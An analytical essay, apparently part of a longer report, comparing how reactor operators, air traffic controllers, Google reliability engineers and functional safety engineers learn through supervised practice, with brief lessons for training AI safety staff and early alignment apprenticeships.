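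This is a sensible method because it ties the length of training to what trainees can do. It still relies on the right list of tasks, and on operators who won't sign for work that isn't good enough. The change could also make the three months easier to test, since plants can now choose different periods. Researchers could compare how candidates from these plants do in the exam and in their first year as operators. They would need to allow for the possibility that better-run plants give trainees more time.

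### What happens on shift, and what doesn't

The NRC has said that it would expect trainees to complete whole shifts during their three months, unless the plant's own rules said otherwise, because they are there to experience the full range of routine work. It had been asked whether a trainee could count a one-hour change in reactor power towards the three months, or a four-hour operation with its preparation and follow-up. A trainee who came in only for such operations would miss the handover, the paperwork and the long uneventful periods in which operators have to stay alert.

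A trainee who spends three months as an extra person in the control room sees mostly routine operation. American plants typically run for 18 months to two years between refuelling shutdowns, so she may never see the reactor stop or start during that time. She will almost certainly never see a serious emergency like Three Mile Island, although the time on shift was part of the response to that accident. Trainees practise these situations in a simulator.

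In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Two possible faults are a safety valve sticking open and a pipe breaking inside the containment building. The NRC classes these as similar events, but operators have to respond to them so differently that one could appear in the plant's practice exam and the other in the real one. An operator might work for decades without seeing either fault, but a trainee can practise both on a simulator in an afternoon and start again after a mistake.

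Simulators also have limits, because they can reproduce only programmed faults and respond correctly only if the underlying model is right. For the five required control changes, the model has to match the fuel most recently loaded into the plant's reactor. Trainees also expect trouble in the simulator, which is poor practice for noticing it in the early morning after dozens of quiet shifts. This may be the best argument for requiring training on shift as well as in the simulator.

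Someone learning to run a monitor for an AI model would face the same problem. In three months beside an engineer, she would learn what ordinary traffic and false alarms look like, but she might not see any serious incidents, so she would need to rehearse those separately.

### Six months of school, then six months on a reactor

The US Navy does much more of its training on real reactors. Future operators, both officers and enlisted sailors, spend about six months in the classroom at Nuclear Power School in South Carolina, then about six months at a prototype, the Navy's term for a working reactor used for training. Some of these reactors are in former submarines moored permanently at Charleston.

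At the prototype, each trainee works through a qualification card, which lists the systems she has to understand, the tasks she has to perform and the watches she has to stand under instruction. For each item, she finds someone qualified, answers their questions or does the task in front of them, and gets their signature. She might have to draw the cooling system from memory, then explain what would happen if a pump stopped. After completing the card, she takes a written exam and goes before an oral board, a panel of qualified people who can follow up on any answer until they find the limits of her understanding.

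The card shows what a trainee still has to learn, and it brings her into contact with many teachers instead of one. Its weakness is that a signature is only as reliable as the questioning that preceded it, and trainees will soon learn who signs most readily. The oral board is a check on this, because its members can ask about anything on the card, whoever signed for it. The NRC (2026) has its own licensing examiners complete a similar signature and certification card as they study alone, take classes and train on the job.

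Of the established schemes, the prototype comes closest to six months spent learning beside practitioners. But its trainees do much more than shadow, since they operate the reactor under supervision and have to pass exams on it. They also arrive with six months of theory. The reactor is there for training, so teaching is central to the staff's job, whereas a civilian control room crew has a power station to run. Graduates must still qualify again on their own ship before they can stand watch there unsupervised.

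### Two people in one job

The NRC has tried to let new members of its own staff, such as the engineers who review designs and inspect plants, learn from the experts they replace. It hires the replacement before the expert leaves, a practice it calls "double encumbering", and pays for an overlap of up to a year.

GAO's *Human Capital* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors, examined the scheme when the NRC expected a third of its staff to be eligible to retire by 2010. The agency had set aside $630,000 a year for overlaps since 2004. In the 2006 financial year it spent about $565,000 on 12 posts, roughly $47,000 each. That was probably less than a year's pay and benefits for an experienced engineer, so many of the overlaps probably lasted less than a year. NRC managers told the auditors that most new staff needed between one and several years to learn their jobs fully, so for many of them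 even a year's overlap would have covered only the start of that period.

Of the 32 managers who answered the auditors' survey, 27 rated the scheme very or extremely valuable. However, just as many gave that rating to flexible working hours, so the ratings are weak evidence of how much knowledge was passed on. The GAO found that the NRC hadn't assessed whether the overlaps worked, and warned that it might be using them too much or too little. The NRC could have tested this by comparing how soon new staff who had an overlap worked unsupervised with how soon those without one did.

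The alternatives also have problems. NRC's *Knowledge Recovery Practices* says that relearning lost knowledge is usually the slowest and most expensive option. Rehiring a retired expert cost about $50,000 in 2006, about the same as an overlap. But NRC's *Human Resources Processes, Policies, and Practices* says that the agency had generally used rehired retirees for urgent work and special projects instead of teaching. Any scheme that relies on experts to teach carries this risk, because they usually have more urgent work than training a successor.

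An overlap also requires the person leaving to give notice early enough for the agency to hire someone, and FEDweek reports that the NRC takes nearly twice the federal target time to make an offer. In the 2023 financial year 199 people left the agency, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024), and it hired 281 from outside against a goal of 400. At the 2006 average cost, overlaps for all 199 would have totalled over $9 million, about fifteen times the old annual budget, though many of those posts wouldn't have needed one. By June 2025 the NRC was under a hiring freeze, and managers could fill a post only if they showed it was critical to the agency's mission.

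## How a shortage of trainers limits air traffic control

Most civilian air traffic controllers in the United States work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Like reactor operators, they train on the real job with a qualified person beside them. Their trainers also have to direct traffic, and many FAA facilities have been short of trainers for more than a decade. The FAA keeps detailed records of its trainees, so we can see fairly well from them what happens when an occupation that teaches by supervised practice has too few supervisors.

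### One position at a time

New controllers without experience spend three to five months at the FAA Academy in Oklahoma City, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a study ordered by Congress. They then go to one of 313 facilities. Towers direct aircraft on the ground and within a few miles of the airport, and approach controls direct aircraft within about 40 miles of it. The FAA calls both types of facility terminals. En route centres direct aircraft flying between airports.

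Each facility divides its work into positions. In a tower, one controller might direct taxiing aircraft while another clears them to take off and land. A trainee first studies the facility's equipment and procedures in a classroom, then practises in a simulator. She then works a position with live traffic, which the FAA makes progressively harder. She talks to the pilots herself, while a certified controller listens on the same frequency and can take over at once. This is reverse shadowing with very little time to step in, because two airliners flying towards each other, each at 500 miles an hour, close a gap of five miles in 18 seconds.

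Like a surgical resident, a trainee is signed off for particular tasks. Once she has qualified on a position, she can work it without a trainer while she learns the next one. She becomes fully certified when she has qualified on all the positions she needs.

Certification also applies to only one facility, so a fully certified controller who transfers has to train again. This takes about a year and a half on average, and some controllers fail. Transferring controllers already know how to control traffic, so much of what they lack must be knowledge of the new airspace and how its controllers work.

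### How long it takes, and how many fail

The FAA grades facilities from level 4 to level 12 by complexity. It usually sends Academy graduates on the terminal track to levels 4 to 7, partly because more of them fail if they start at a busier facility. Some later transfer to a larger terminal. All the centres are level 10 to 12, so graduates who go there start with difficult airspace.

The National Academies used records of every controller since 2010 to calculate how long certification takes. The averages below are for the 2019 group, except the one for large terminals, which is from 2018 and covers controllers who first certified at a smaller facility.

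| Facility | FAA's goal | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals, levels 4 to 6 | 1.5 years | 1.6 to 1.9 years |
| Terminals, levels 7 to 9 | 2 years | 2.2 to 3.0 years |
| Terminals, levels 10 to 12 | 2.5 years | About 5 years, including time working at the smaller facility |
| En route centres | 3 years | 4.3 years |

In the 2019 group, 21% failed at the Academy and another 9% at their facility. By the time of the study, 61% had certified and 7% were still training. Academy graduates certified at lower rates than this average, 55% at terminals and 46% at centres. People who had worked as controllers before, mostly in the military, skip the Academy, and about 81% of them certify.

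The overall success rate fell from 81% for the 2010 group to 61% nine years later. Most of the extra failures were at the Academy, where the failure rate rose from 7% to 21%. The failure rate at facilities fell only from 11% to 9%, but it should have fallen by about as much as the Academy's rose if the Academy had only been failing people who would otherwise have failed later. Failing those people earlier could help the facilities, because working controllers would spend less time teaching them. The National Academies recommended that the FAA find out why success rates had dropped.

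### When the teachers are also the staff

Retired controllers teach classes and simulator sessions at about 150 facilities, but only a facility's own certified controllers can train people on live traffic. The retirees are contractors, not FAA employees, and aren't up to date with how the facility works. The FAA struggles to find enough of them even for classroom teaching, and many don't want to travel to Oklahoma City for part-time work.

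Suppose a tower has two positions open, and a trainee has qualified on one of them. On a normal day, a certified controller works that position while the trainee learns the other with her trainer. If that controller is off sick, the manager can keep both positions staffed by putting the trainee on the one she knows and her trainer on the other, but then she gets no training on the second position that day.

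If this happens often, she will take longer to certify. Suppose she needs 500 hours of supervised practice on the second position. At ten hours a week she would finish in just under a year, but at six she would need about 19 months. During the extra months the tower has one fewer fully certified controller, and so one fewer person who could teach the next trainee. Other controllers continue to retire or transfer, so the shortage lasts longer and delays other trainees too.

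In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025*, the FAA warns that using trainees too often on positions they already know delays full certification, much as the wrapping machine held back the apprentice butchers. It also accepts that a facility can take only so many trainees without "delaying or degrading" their training.

Several national figures fit this explanation. The National Academies report that the FAA lost an average of 1,330 controllers and trainees a year between 2013 and 2023 and hired 1,210. The number of fully certified controllers fell by about 950. Overtime rose from 1.7% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, when it cost $259 million. (The FAA's years end in September.) Average training time at the centres rose from 3.1 years for the 2010 group to 4.3 years for the 2019 group.

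The timing of that last increase doesn't fit the theory well, though. At the busiest facilities, the 2015 group took about three years to train, roughly as long as the 2010 group, even though the number of certified controllers was already falling. The pandemic interrupted the 2019 group's training, and the FAA blames it for much of the delay. But the pandemic can't be the whole explanation either, because it also interrupted training at small towers, where training times hardly changed.

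The National Academies also found that trainees didn't generally take longer at facilities where certified controllers made up a small share of the staff. They thought a lack of trainers might still be a problem at some of the largest facilities. Short staffing and slow training plausibly make each other worse, and FAA managers recognise this, but nobody has measured how much of the delay it causes. A better test would compare how many hours of live training each trainee received, since a facility can have plenty of certified controllers and still give them no time to teach.

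### A ceiling of 35%

The FAA said in its 2023 workforce plan that it tries to keep trainees below 35% of all controllers at terminals and at centres. Trainees include certified controllers who are retraining after a transfer. At 35%, a facility would have just under two fully certified controllers for each trainee. The FAA uses the ceiling to control the flow of trainees so that facilities can teach them and still handle each day's traffic. It also compares training times with its goals, because the ratio doesn't show whether trainees are progressing.

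The 35% ceiling looks like a rule of thumb. The share of trainees reached 44% in the years before the 1981 controllers' strike, and 52% in the rebuilding after President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 strikers. The system can therefore operate with far more trainees than the ceiling allows, but these figures don't measure how well the trainees learned or how much traffic the FAA had to restrict in the meantime.

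In September 2025 about 25% of controllers at facilities were trainees, going by the staffing tables in the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. That is well below the ceiling, but the share varies widely between facilities. At New York's approach control, 71 of 183 controllers were trainees, or 39%. At Meacham Tower in Fort Worth, 16 of 27 were, or 59%. A spare trainer at one facility doesn't help a trainee at another. The ratio is also based only on the number of people, while how many trainees a mentor can take depends on hours as well.

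### What the FAA has tried since 2025

In February 2025 the government announced a hiring drive. The FAA raised starting pay at the Academy by nearly 30%, shortened the hiring process and took on 2,028 trainees that year, the most since 2008. After losses of 1,460, the workforce grew by 568. But the number of certified controllers, including those retraining after a transfer, rose only from 11,686 to about 11,695. Almost all the growth was in trainees, as one would expect in the first year of a hiring drive.

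Hiring has continued at a similar pace. By May 2026 the FAA had met 60% of that year's target of 2,200 hires, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026). The FAA plans to hire 6,900 people between 2026 and 2028, but expects to have only about 620 more fully certified controllers by the end of that period. Many of the new hires will still be training, and others will have replaced people who left. The FAA expects trainees who fail at the Academy or at a facility to account for 55% of its losses over the three years, and retirements for only 14%. It calls training capacity "the primary constraint on workforce growth".

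The FAA is installing tower simulators across 117 facilities. Contractors can teach on these, which saves working controllers' time. The FAA often says the simulators shorten training by 27%, but its 2025 plan gives the figure as "up to 27 percent" and attributes it to a 2021 study. Even if the saving is real, tower simulators won't help much at the centres, where certification takes longest.

Since 2024 some colleges have offered the Academy's training themselves, so their graduates can go straight to a facility. By September 2025 the FAA had approved 11 such programmes at 10 schools. Earlier that year, when only five schools were taking part, it had expected to hire about 25 graduates annually. The programmes reduce the load on the Academy, but their graduates still need a certified controller to sit beside them when they work live traffic. If the colleges expand faster than the facilities'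 capacity to teach, trainees could end up waiting for training at the facilities instead of for a place at the Academy.

The FAA now accepts applications all year from people who have already worked as controllers, and in 2024 it received more than 3,000, up from about 1,300. Experienced recruits need less training and fail less often, so a trainer can qualify more of them in the same time. But few can fill the gaps at en route centres, because most come from the military, which runs towers and approach controls but no en route centres. Only 30 experienced recruits went to centres between 2015 and 2024.

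In 2025, almost 400 controllers and supervisors who could have retired took a bonus to stay, which cost about $12.3 million in total, or roughly $31,000 each. The FAA credits the bonus with keeping them, but some would have stayed anyway. Only about a quarter of controllers retire in their first year of eligibility. If the same share of the 400 would have left without the bonus, the FAA paid about $123,000 for each person it kept. That is still less than the $138,000 in pay and benefits that it expected to spend on an average trainee in 2023, and an experienced controller can both direct traffic and teach. However, retirements in 2025 were slightly higher than the FAA had projected, so the bonus didn't obviously reduce them.

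**Protected training time.** The National Training Initiative, which the FAA started in 2019 and revived after the pandemic, sets the number of hours each trainee should get every week. The agency tracks each trainee's progress and intervenes where it is slow. At several facilities, a team from the FAA and the controllers' union has reorganised training and moved out managers who weren't giving it enough priority. The initiative is the remedy aimed most directly at the bottleneck, but in early 2025 the National Academies thought it was too soon to tell whether it was working.

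An AI safety team could copy the weekly minimum with almost no effort. It would at least show the team when urgent work was leaving too little time for teaching.

### Other explanations for the shortage

The shortage of controllers began with too little hiring, not a lack of trainers. The National Academies found that between 2013 and 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its own staffing model called for. Budget cuts forced a hiring freeze in 2013, a government shutdown interrupted hiring and training in 2019, and the pandemic interrupted them again in 2020. The FAA made no plans to catch up until 2023. In June of that year, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that critical facilities had serious shortages and that the FAA had no plan to deal with them. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, pointed out that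 the FAA gained only 15 fully certified controllers in 2023 (NATCA, 2024).

There is no shortage of applicants either. The FAA received about 14,200 applications in 2024 and hired 1,811 people. Many applicants failed the aptitude test or chose not to take it, but the agency still met its hiring goal.

Poor allocation of controllers is another part of the problem. Since at least 2010, about 30% of facilities have been more than 10% below their staffing targets, and about 30% have been more than 10% above. The FAA relies on controllers to volunteer to move. Since 2016, an average of 218 controllers a year have transferred out of overstaffed facilities, but only 45 of them went to understaffed ones. The National Academies counted about 1,700 full-time staff at terminals more than 15% over target and recommended paying more of them to move.

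Transferring controllers would be faster than training newcomers, but each one would still need about a year and a half of training from the new facility's existing staff. It would do little for the centres, because none has staff to spare and terminal controllers would need a lot of extra training. The centres have to hire new people and wait roughly five years. Trainer supply probably matters most there, since it limits how quickly a facility can recover from a shortage that began with too little hiring.

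The FAA puts more weight on scheduling. In an average eight-hour shift in 2025, controllers spent about four hours directing traffic and 1.2 hours on other duties, and were available for another 2.3. Managers draw up the schedules by hand, and the agency argues that better software could raise the time spent directing traffic to five hours, which would have the same effect as meeting its staffing target. If controllers have that much spare time, facilities should be able to do more training, unless the spare hours come when traffic is too light for live training.

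The union blames the staffing model. In NATCA (2025), it rejected the National Academies' conclusions and said the FAA was about 3,800 controllers short. The disagreement sharpened in May 2026, when the FAA cut its target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563. Ryan's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* reports that the union had helped develop the old target but had no part in the new one.

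Most of the cut comes from a change in how much time the FAA assumes controllers spend on leave, training and other duties. The FAA used to assume that it needed 214 controllers on staff for every 100 it needed at work on a busy day. It now assumes 187, which by itself would reduce the old target to about 12,800. The National Academies thought the union's preferred method overestimated the time needed for other duties, but warned that the FAA's traditional method might underestimate the time needed for training. If it does, a facility could reach its new target and still have too little time to train new controllers.

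## How software and functional safety engineers earn independent work

An air traffic trainer may have only seconds to correct a trainee's mistake. Engineers who keep large websites running, whom Google calls site reliability engineers, usually have minutes and can undo many of their mistakes. They take turns being on call, when a monitoring system alerts them, day or night, if something breaks. The engineer on call may have to respond within five minutes to a fault that is costing the company money.

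Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes how the company prepares new site reliability engineers for on-call work. Google treats readiness for this work as a sign of wider competence, because someone who can take a shift responsibly knows enough about the system to work out the rest. The paper warns against the common shortcut of giving a new engineer all the routine requests on his first day and telling him it will make sense eventually. People who cope well with confusion may survive this, but other capable engineers leave.

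### One alert, from the checklist to the rota

Suppose a photo-sharing service splits its traffic equally among three data centres. One afternoon an alert shows that 5% of uploads are failing, when the usual figure is below 0.1%. An hour earlier, engineers had released a faulty new version of the software to one data centre. About 15% of uploads are failing there and almost none elsewhere.

*Training Site Reliability Engineers* (Petoff, van Winkel and colleagues, 2019) describes the fixed order in which Google teaches its engineers to deal with an incident. The engineer first works out how many users the fault affects and how badly. She then limits the harm with something quick and reversible, and only afterwards looks for the cause. Here she should send uploads to the other two data centres, check that the failures stop, and then undo the release. A beginner may be tempted to look for the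 bug first, while users go on losing photos.

A trainee starts preparing long before she handles such an alert. For each part of the system, the Google Search team's checklist lists the engineers who know it best, documents to read and questions to answer. For the photo service, she might trace an upload from a user's phone to the disk that stores it, and explain what could stop uploads without affecting viewing. Her mentor checks the answers. The team also asks each newcomer to rewrite one or two of the checklist's most outdated sections, which gives her a reason to talk to the experts. At first she may be able to look at the live system but not change it. Some teams give trainees more permissions as they show they are ready.

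The trainee also reads postmortems, which are blame-free reports on earlier outages. One might describe an engineer who spent 40 minutes looking for a similar bug before moving the traffic. Some teams discuss these reports with the people who wrote them, so a trainee can ask about anything they didn't think to write down.

**Rehearsed incidents.** Many teams act out an incident once a week in a game they call the Wheel of Misfortune. For example, the engineer running the game might announce an upload alert. The trainee asks to see failures broken down by data centre, and the engineer describes the graph. When she says she would move the traffic, he tells her that the other two data centres are now each carrying 50% more traffic and running out of capacity. The game lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and the team watches. Because the trainee has to say what she is looking for and why, her colleagues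 can hear where her reasoning goes wrong.

Teams also practise on real equipment, because talking through an incident doesn't show whether a trainee can find the right command. They take a copy of the system away from real users, feed it artificial traffic and break something. The Search team does this every quarter, and everyone predicts beforehand how the system will react. The exercise often exposes unplanned bugs, which a reactor simulator can't do.

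Google built a small photo service for its new engineers to repair in groups of three. The instructor fixes the first fault while the class follows, then gives less help with each of the next three. This is much the same as the modelling, coaching and fading of cognitive apprenticeship. Smaller companies can run this kind of exercise cheaply. Petoff and colleagues report that the Swiss firm AdNovum gives trainees a virtual machine (a simulated computer they can easily reset) and a script that breaks part of it.

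**Shadowing.** Once the trainee has finished the checklist, the system starts copying alerts to her, at first only in working hours. When the upload alert arrives, she opens the same graphs as the engineer on duty and forms her own view, but the engineer decides what to do. Afterwards he explains why he moved the traffic before he knew the cause. If the incident needs a postmortem, they write it together. Google recommends that a trainee shadow several engineers, partly so that more of the team can decide whether to trust her.

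Some teams then use **reverse shadowing**, in which the trainee handles the alert herself while the experienced engineer diagnoses the fault separately without changing anything. If she overlooks the difference between the data centres, he can ask her where the failures are coming from instead of taking over. His own diagnosis also makes him less likely to accept a plausible but wrong one from her.

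Some teams set a final exam before trainees take their own on-call shifts, and others accept a completed checklist. Petoff and colleagues describe a company with nearly 1,000 developers and only eight reliability engineers, which has no formal test and too few people for reverse shadowing. New engineers there usually shadow a shift, then take the lead when they feel ready and their teammates agree. At least one colleague is always available to help, so working independently is a smaller step for them than for a surgeon operating alone.

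### How long it takes

Most teams at Google expect a new engineer to go on call after three to nine months, according to Google's *On-Call*, and Petoff and colleagues put the upper limit at a year. *On-Call* describes a new team in California that had three months to take over some services from colleagues in Washington state. It had two experienced reliability engineers, a software developer from another part of the company and four new hires. The team practised about two dozen tasks, such as moving traffic and undoing a bad release. After two months, the two experienced engineers and the developer began shadowing the old team, and a month later they took over with the old team as backup. The four new hires then shadowed these three before joining the rota, so they needed more than three months.

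A trainee may not see many incidents in that time. Google aims for no more than two per shift, though it doesn't want the number close to zero, because engineers who never handle incidents forget how. On a team that meets this target, a trainee who shadows ten shifts will see at most 20 incidents, most of them probably minor. She has to rehearse the serious ones separately, as a trainee reactor operator does.

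### Grades for people who judge safety

Functional safety engineers design and check the systems that keep a plant, train or vehicle safe when something goes wrong, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The main international standard, IEC 61508, requires people to be competent for their particular duties and requires employers to consider how much supervision each person needs. But Generowicz (2013) points out in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment* that the standard doesn't specify how to define or assess competence.

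In Britain, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, published a guide to these competencies in 1999. It revised the guide in 2007 with the British Computer Society and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. The three bodies also wrote guidance for employers on managing competence. Employers don't have to follow it, but those who do will normally be doing enough to comply with the law, and inspectors may cite it as good practice. The IET's *Code of Practice* (2016) sets out the competencies and evidence that specific tasks require.

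The 2007 guide has three grades, which the ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) summarises. (Independent safety assessors judge whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them. They work separately from the people who design and run it.)

| Grade | What the engineer has shown | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised practitioner | Enough knowledge of good practice to work on the task | By a practitioner or expert |
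| Practitioner | The same knowledge, plus experience of doing the task | Not needed |
| Expert | An understanding of why engineers work as they do and how systems have failed before | Not needed, even in novel situations |

A supervised practitioner does real work, so this level is a form of apprenticeship rather than shadowing. Employers can also recruit at this level. A Ministry of Defence (MOD) template lists it as the minimum for several engineering skills, including the use of analytical techniques. An engineer can be at different levels for different tasks, as a surgical resident can.

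Suppose a supervised practitioner has to work out how likely the tank's valve is to fail when needed. Records suggest that valves of this type jam about once in 100 years, and the plant tests its valve once a year. A jammed valve would go unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that it is jammed at any given moment is about 0.5%. But the records may come from plants that handle clean water, while this tank holds a sticky resin. If the resin makes jams ten times as common, the chance is nearly 5%.

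Generowicz says exams can assess this kind of calculation but not the judgement of whether failure data are relevant. An engineer at the lower grade can do the calculation while her supervisor asks where the failure rate came from, but she should be asking that herself before she works unsupervised.

Generowicz's paper compares the leading certificates in functional safety. A typical course lasts three days with an exam on the fourth, though candidates for that certificate also need three years' experience. He asks which qualification best measures competence and answers that none does. The ISA Working Group also treats training as useful evidence, but not enough by itself. To justify a higher grade, an assessor can point to past projects, examined courses, qualifications, and contributions to published papers or safety standards. An employer or client can check these claims against records,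 and some clients also interview the assessor. The engineer with the valve might present several assessments she worked on and show which problems she found without help.

Projects on a CV are weaker evidence of character. The framework expects assessors to resist improper influence and to act when something threatens their independence, but clients don't usually specify this when they hire an assessor. Clients also need some expertise to judge the evidence, and the working group suggests they bring in a safety adviser if necessary.

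### Readiness for a shift and competence to judge

Google's teams decide whether an engineer can take the next shift on a particular service. They can watch her do nearly the same job beforehand and see within minutes whether the uploads recover. A functional safety engineer may approve a valve and never find out whether she was right, because the pressure may never rise high enough to test it. Her assessors therefore have to rely more on how she reached past judgements than on how they turned out.

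Supervision differs too. An engineer on call may need help immediately, so a colleague has to be available. A supervisor can usually take several days to check a functional safety engineer's calculations before anyone builds the system. That time makes it easier to give a beginner important work, provided the supervisor does check it.

Someone who responds to alerts from a monitor on an AI model could qualify in much the same way as Google's engineers. Deciding whether test results justify releasing the model is closer to independent safety assessment. A company that had approved someone to respond to alerts would still know little about their fitness to make release decisions.

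### Confidence, accidents and other evidence

Google surveyed engineers before and after its week-long orientation, and their average confidence rose by nearly two points on a seven-point scale. Petoff and colleagues report that 89% gained at least one point and 29% at least three. These results concern the orientation, not the shadowing that comes later, and a confident engineer can still make an outage worse. Google's trainers eventually found the scale too vague, so they began asking whether people could do a particular task with help, from the documentation, or from memory. They also surveyed the engineers' managers up to six months later. The new surveys are an improvement, but they still rely on opinions.

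The new California team's results are also weak evidence. Google reports that the team took over with no loss of service quality and cut machine costs by 40%, but this is one company's account of one success, with no comparison.

Google could run a better test, since it has hundreds of on-call rotas and only some teams use reverse shadowing. It could compare how quickly new engineers on teams with and without reverse shadowing restore service in their first six months on call, allowing for how difficult each service is to run. More than 99% of new engineers attend orientation, but only about half complete the later classes on incidents and going on call, so Google could also compare those who complete the classes with those who don't.

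In functional safety, Generowicz attributes at least 90% of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012 to several mistakes in design, operation or management rather than random equipment failure. This is a good reason to care about competence, but it doesn't show that grading people prevents accidents. He also describes competency assessment as successful across Australian trades and professions, though his own firm had used the British guide since 2004.

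Aviation has a much better safety record. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check it properly against its safety requirements. The accidents it discusses came from inadequate requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Aviation also has strict regulators, independent checks and backup equipment, so competence schemes can't fully explain its record. But these accidents suggest that the hardest part of the job is working out what could go wrong, which is also difficult to test engineers on.

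### Whether AI safety should borrow these schemes

Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the safety of critical computer systems, argue that AI developers have neglected much of this experience. They examined company and government frameworks for managing dangerous models. None discussed requirements for the whole system or separate safeguards to compensate for an unreliable model. The frameworks relied on testers who try to make the model misbehave, and on further training to correct it. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise this approach because it makes a model that engineers can't vouch for the main protection. In a chemical plant, engineers would add a simpler device that they could vouch for, such as a valve that works independently of the main controls.

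Their paper is about how to show that a system is safe, not how to train people. Some safety engineers go further and want AI companies to set competence requirements for anyone who makes safety-critical decisions, as nuclear and aerospace companies do.

The main reply is that AI models lack the stable specifications that traditional safety engineering relies on. An engineer can write down the pressure at which a valve must close, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know everything people will use it for, and nobody understands in detail how it produces its answers. Bloomfield and Rushby accept both points and would leave much of the analysis to the companies that build products on the model, because those companies know how they will use it.

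The same problem would affect competence schemes, though Bloomfield and Rushby don't discuss this. To grade an engineer, assessors need a list of tasks and some agreement on what good work looks like. But an engineer may be excellent at finding flaws in this year's models using methods that stop working on next year's. This is a strong objection to a fixed syllabus or a permanent grade, but a weaker one to signing people off for narrower tasks, such as noticing that a checking program is broken or keeping a test network sealed off from the internet.

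Google's services change constantly too, and its teams have newcomers update the checklist to keep up. But Google can measure whether uploads are working, while people still disagree about what makes a model safe enough to release. Experienced engineers could disagree about a trainee's judgement of a new model even if they agreed on how well she had handled the upload alert.

The British scheme expects experts to cope with unfamiliar situations, and the ISA Working Group recommends assessing competence more strictly when a design is new or untried. By that reasoning, the novelty of AI models calls for more care in deciding who may judge them. Finding assessors is difficult, however, because AI safety has far fewer recorded failures to draw on than functional safety, which has decades of them. An AI safety team could still use the two lower grades for a few well-understood tasks, and recheck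 each sign-off when a new model changes the work.

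## Two early experiments in AI safety: a single apprentice and Refine

Unlike functional safety engineers, researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, do not broadly agree on what good work looks like, and some doubt that anyone has found the right approach yet. In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth took on a single apprentice to find out whether he could train someone to work on problems of this kind. A year later Adam Shimi tried a different method with five people, in a programme called Refine. Both wanted to produce researchers rather than engineers, so their experiments are mostly about whether people can learn research taste.

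### An apprentice who asked

Wentworth (2021) explains in *The Apprentice Experiment* that he planned to advertise for an apprentice, screen the replies for basic technical skill and a compatible personality, then choose someone at random. He wanted to test his training, and the success of someone already exceptional would have told him little about it. Before he could advertise, Aysajan posted "Can I be Your Apprentice?" on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with alignment researchers. They talked, got on well and started within weeks.

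Aysajan taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. He wanted to do original AI research, but nobody he worked with could guide him. Wentworth thought Aysajan's CV was ordinary enough for the experiment, but worried that few people would have the nerve to make such a request in public, which might make the result hard to repeat.

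Wentworth preferred training people to searching for them, because a longer list of required skills makes searching harder much faster than it lengthens training. Suppose the work needs five unrelated skills, and one person in ten has any given one. Only one person in 100,000 has all five, and a sixth makes it one in a million. If each skill takes six months to learn, the sixth adds only six months to the training. In practice skills tend to go together, so the search is easier than this. The argument also assumes that an ordinary recruit can learn every skill on the list.

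He also believed that problems nobody understands have more in common with one another than with routine work in their own fields. He reasoned that if these problems required only specialist knowledge, specialists would already be making progress on them. Aysajan could therefore practise on other hard problems first. Alignment is a poor place to practise because researchers get little feedback on whether they are right.

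Wentworth most wanted to pass on what Harry Collins would call unrecognised knowledge, which he thought an apprentice could pick up only by watching, trying things and getting feedback, ideally every day. He also hoped for the gain of two standard deviations that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom had reported from one-to-one tutoring, enough to lift an average pupil above about 98% of an ordinary class. But Bloom's pupils were learning set material, which Wentworth was trying to teach his apprentice to work without.

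### A practice loop that never got going

Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from a few assumptions about reasoning, and Aysajan's first exercise was to find other systems that satisfy those assumptions. Wentworth then asked him to read Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and every course description in a leading technical university's catalogue. They also discussed a problem from Aysajan's research about a change in India's farm subsidies, and they spent a few days on writing. To help Aysajan find 10 or 20 hard problems to work on, Wentworth asked which magic powers or science-fiction technologies he would like to have.

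When a reader later asked how the apprenticeship had gone, Wentworth replied that he and Aysajan had never properly established regular practice on hard problems. He blamed this partly on letting Aysajan choose what to work on, and thought he should have assigned the problems himself, especially early on. They had also spent a lot of time at the start on how to choose a good research problem, which he would now leave until later, as cognitive apprenticeship does.

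Wentworth also got the order of the technical teaching wrong. He realised quite late that Aysajan lacked the basic skill of working from a typical concrete example when dealing with an abstract idea. He came to think that people get much more out of technical study once they can do this.

Wentworth later taught teams at MATS, a programme that places groups of trainees with research mentors. He concluded that, for the same amount of his attention, about three people working full time on the same problems in one room stay far more focused than a single apprentice. This is one teacher's impression, and the teams differed from Aysajan in other ways as well, but it is some evidence against Wentworth's original theory, which relied heavily on one-to-one contact.

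The apprenticeship did improve his teaching. About half of the exercises in his later guide for MATS were ones he had first tried on Aysajan, and he designed others to fix weaknesses he had noticed while they worked together.

Wentworth set no measure of success in advance, but he said the result would be obvious if the project went as well as he hoped. It fell short of that loose test. One case can't show how often apprenticeships work, and nobody knows what Aysajan would have learned on his own in the same months.

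Because Aysajan volunteered, though, the disappointing result is more informative than a success would have been. He was keen and mathematically trained, so sceptics could have credited a success to his own drive. When even a promising apprentice doesn't settle into regular practice, the arrangement itself is a plausible cause, but a poor match between the two men or too little free time could also explain the result. The case is therefore more useful as a guide to what a mentor should teach first than as evidence of whether apprenticeship works.

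### Three months without a mentor's agenda

Shimi complained that apprenticeships produce the wrong kind of researcher. When he announced Refine in 2022, he wrote that existing programmes had participants work under established researchers, on directions those researchers had already chosen. He thought the field had far too few approaches to alignment and needed people who would start new ones, and he cited Wentworth as one of several models.

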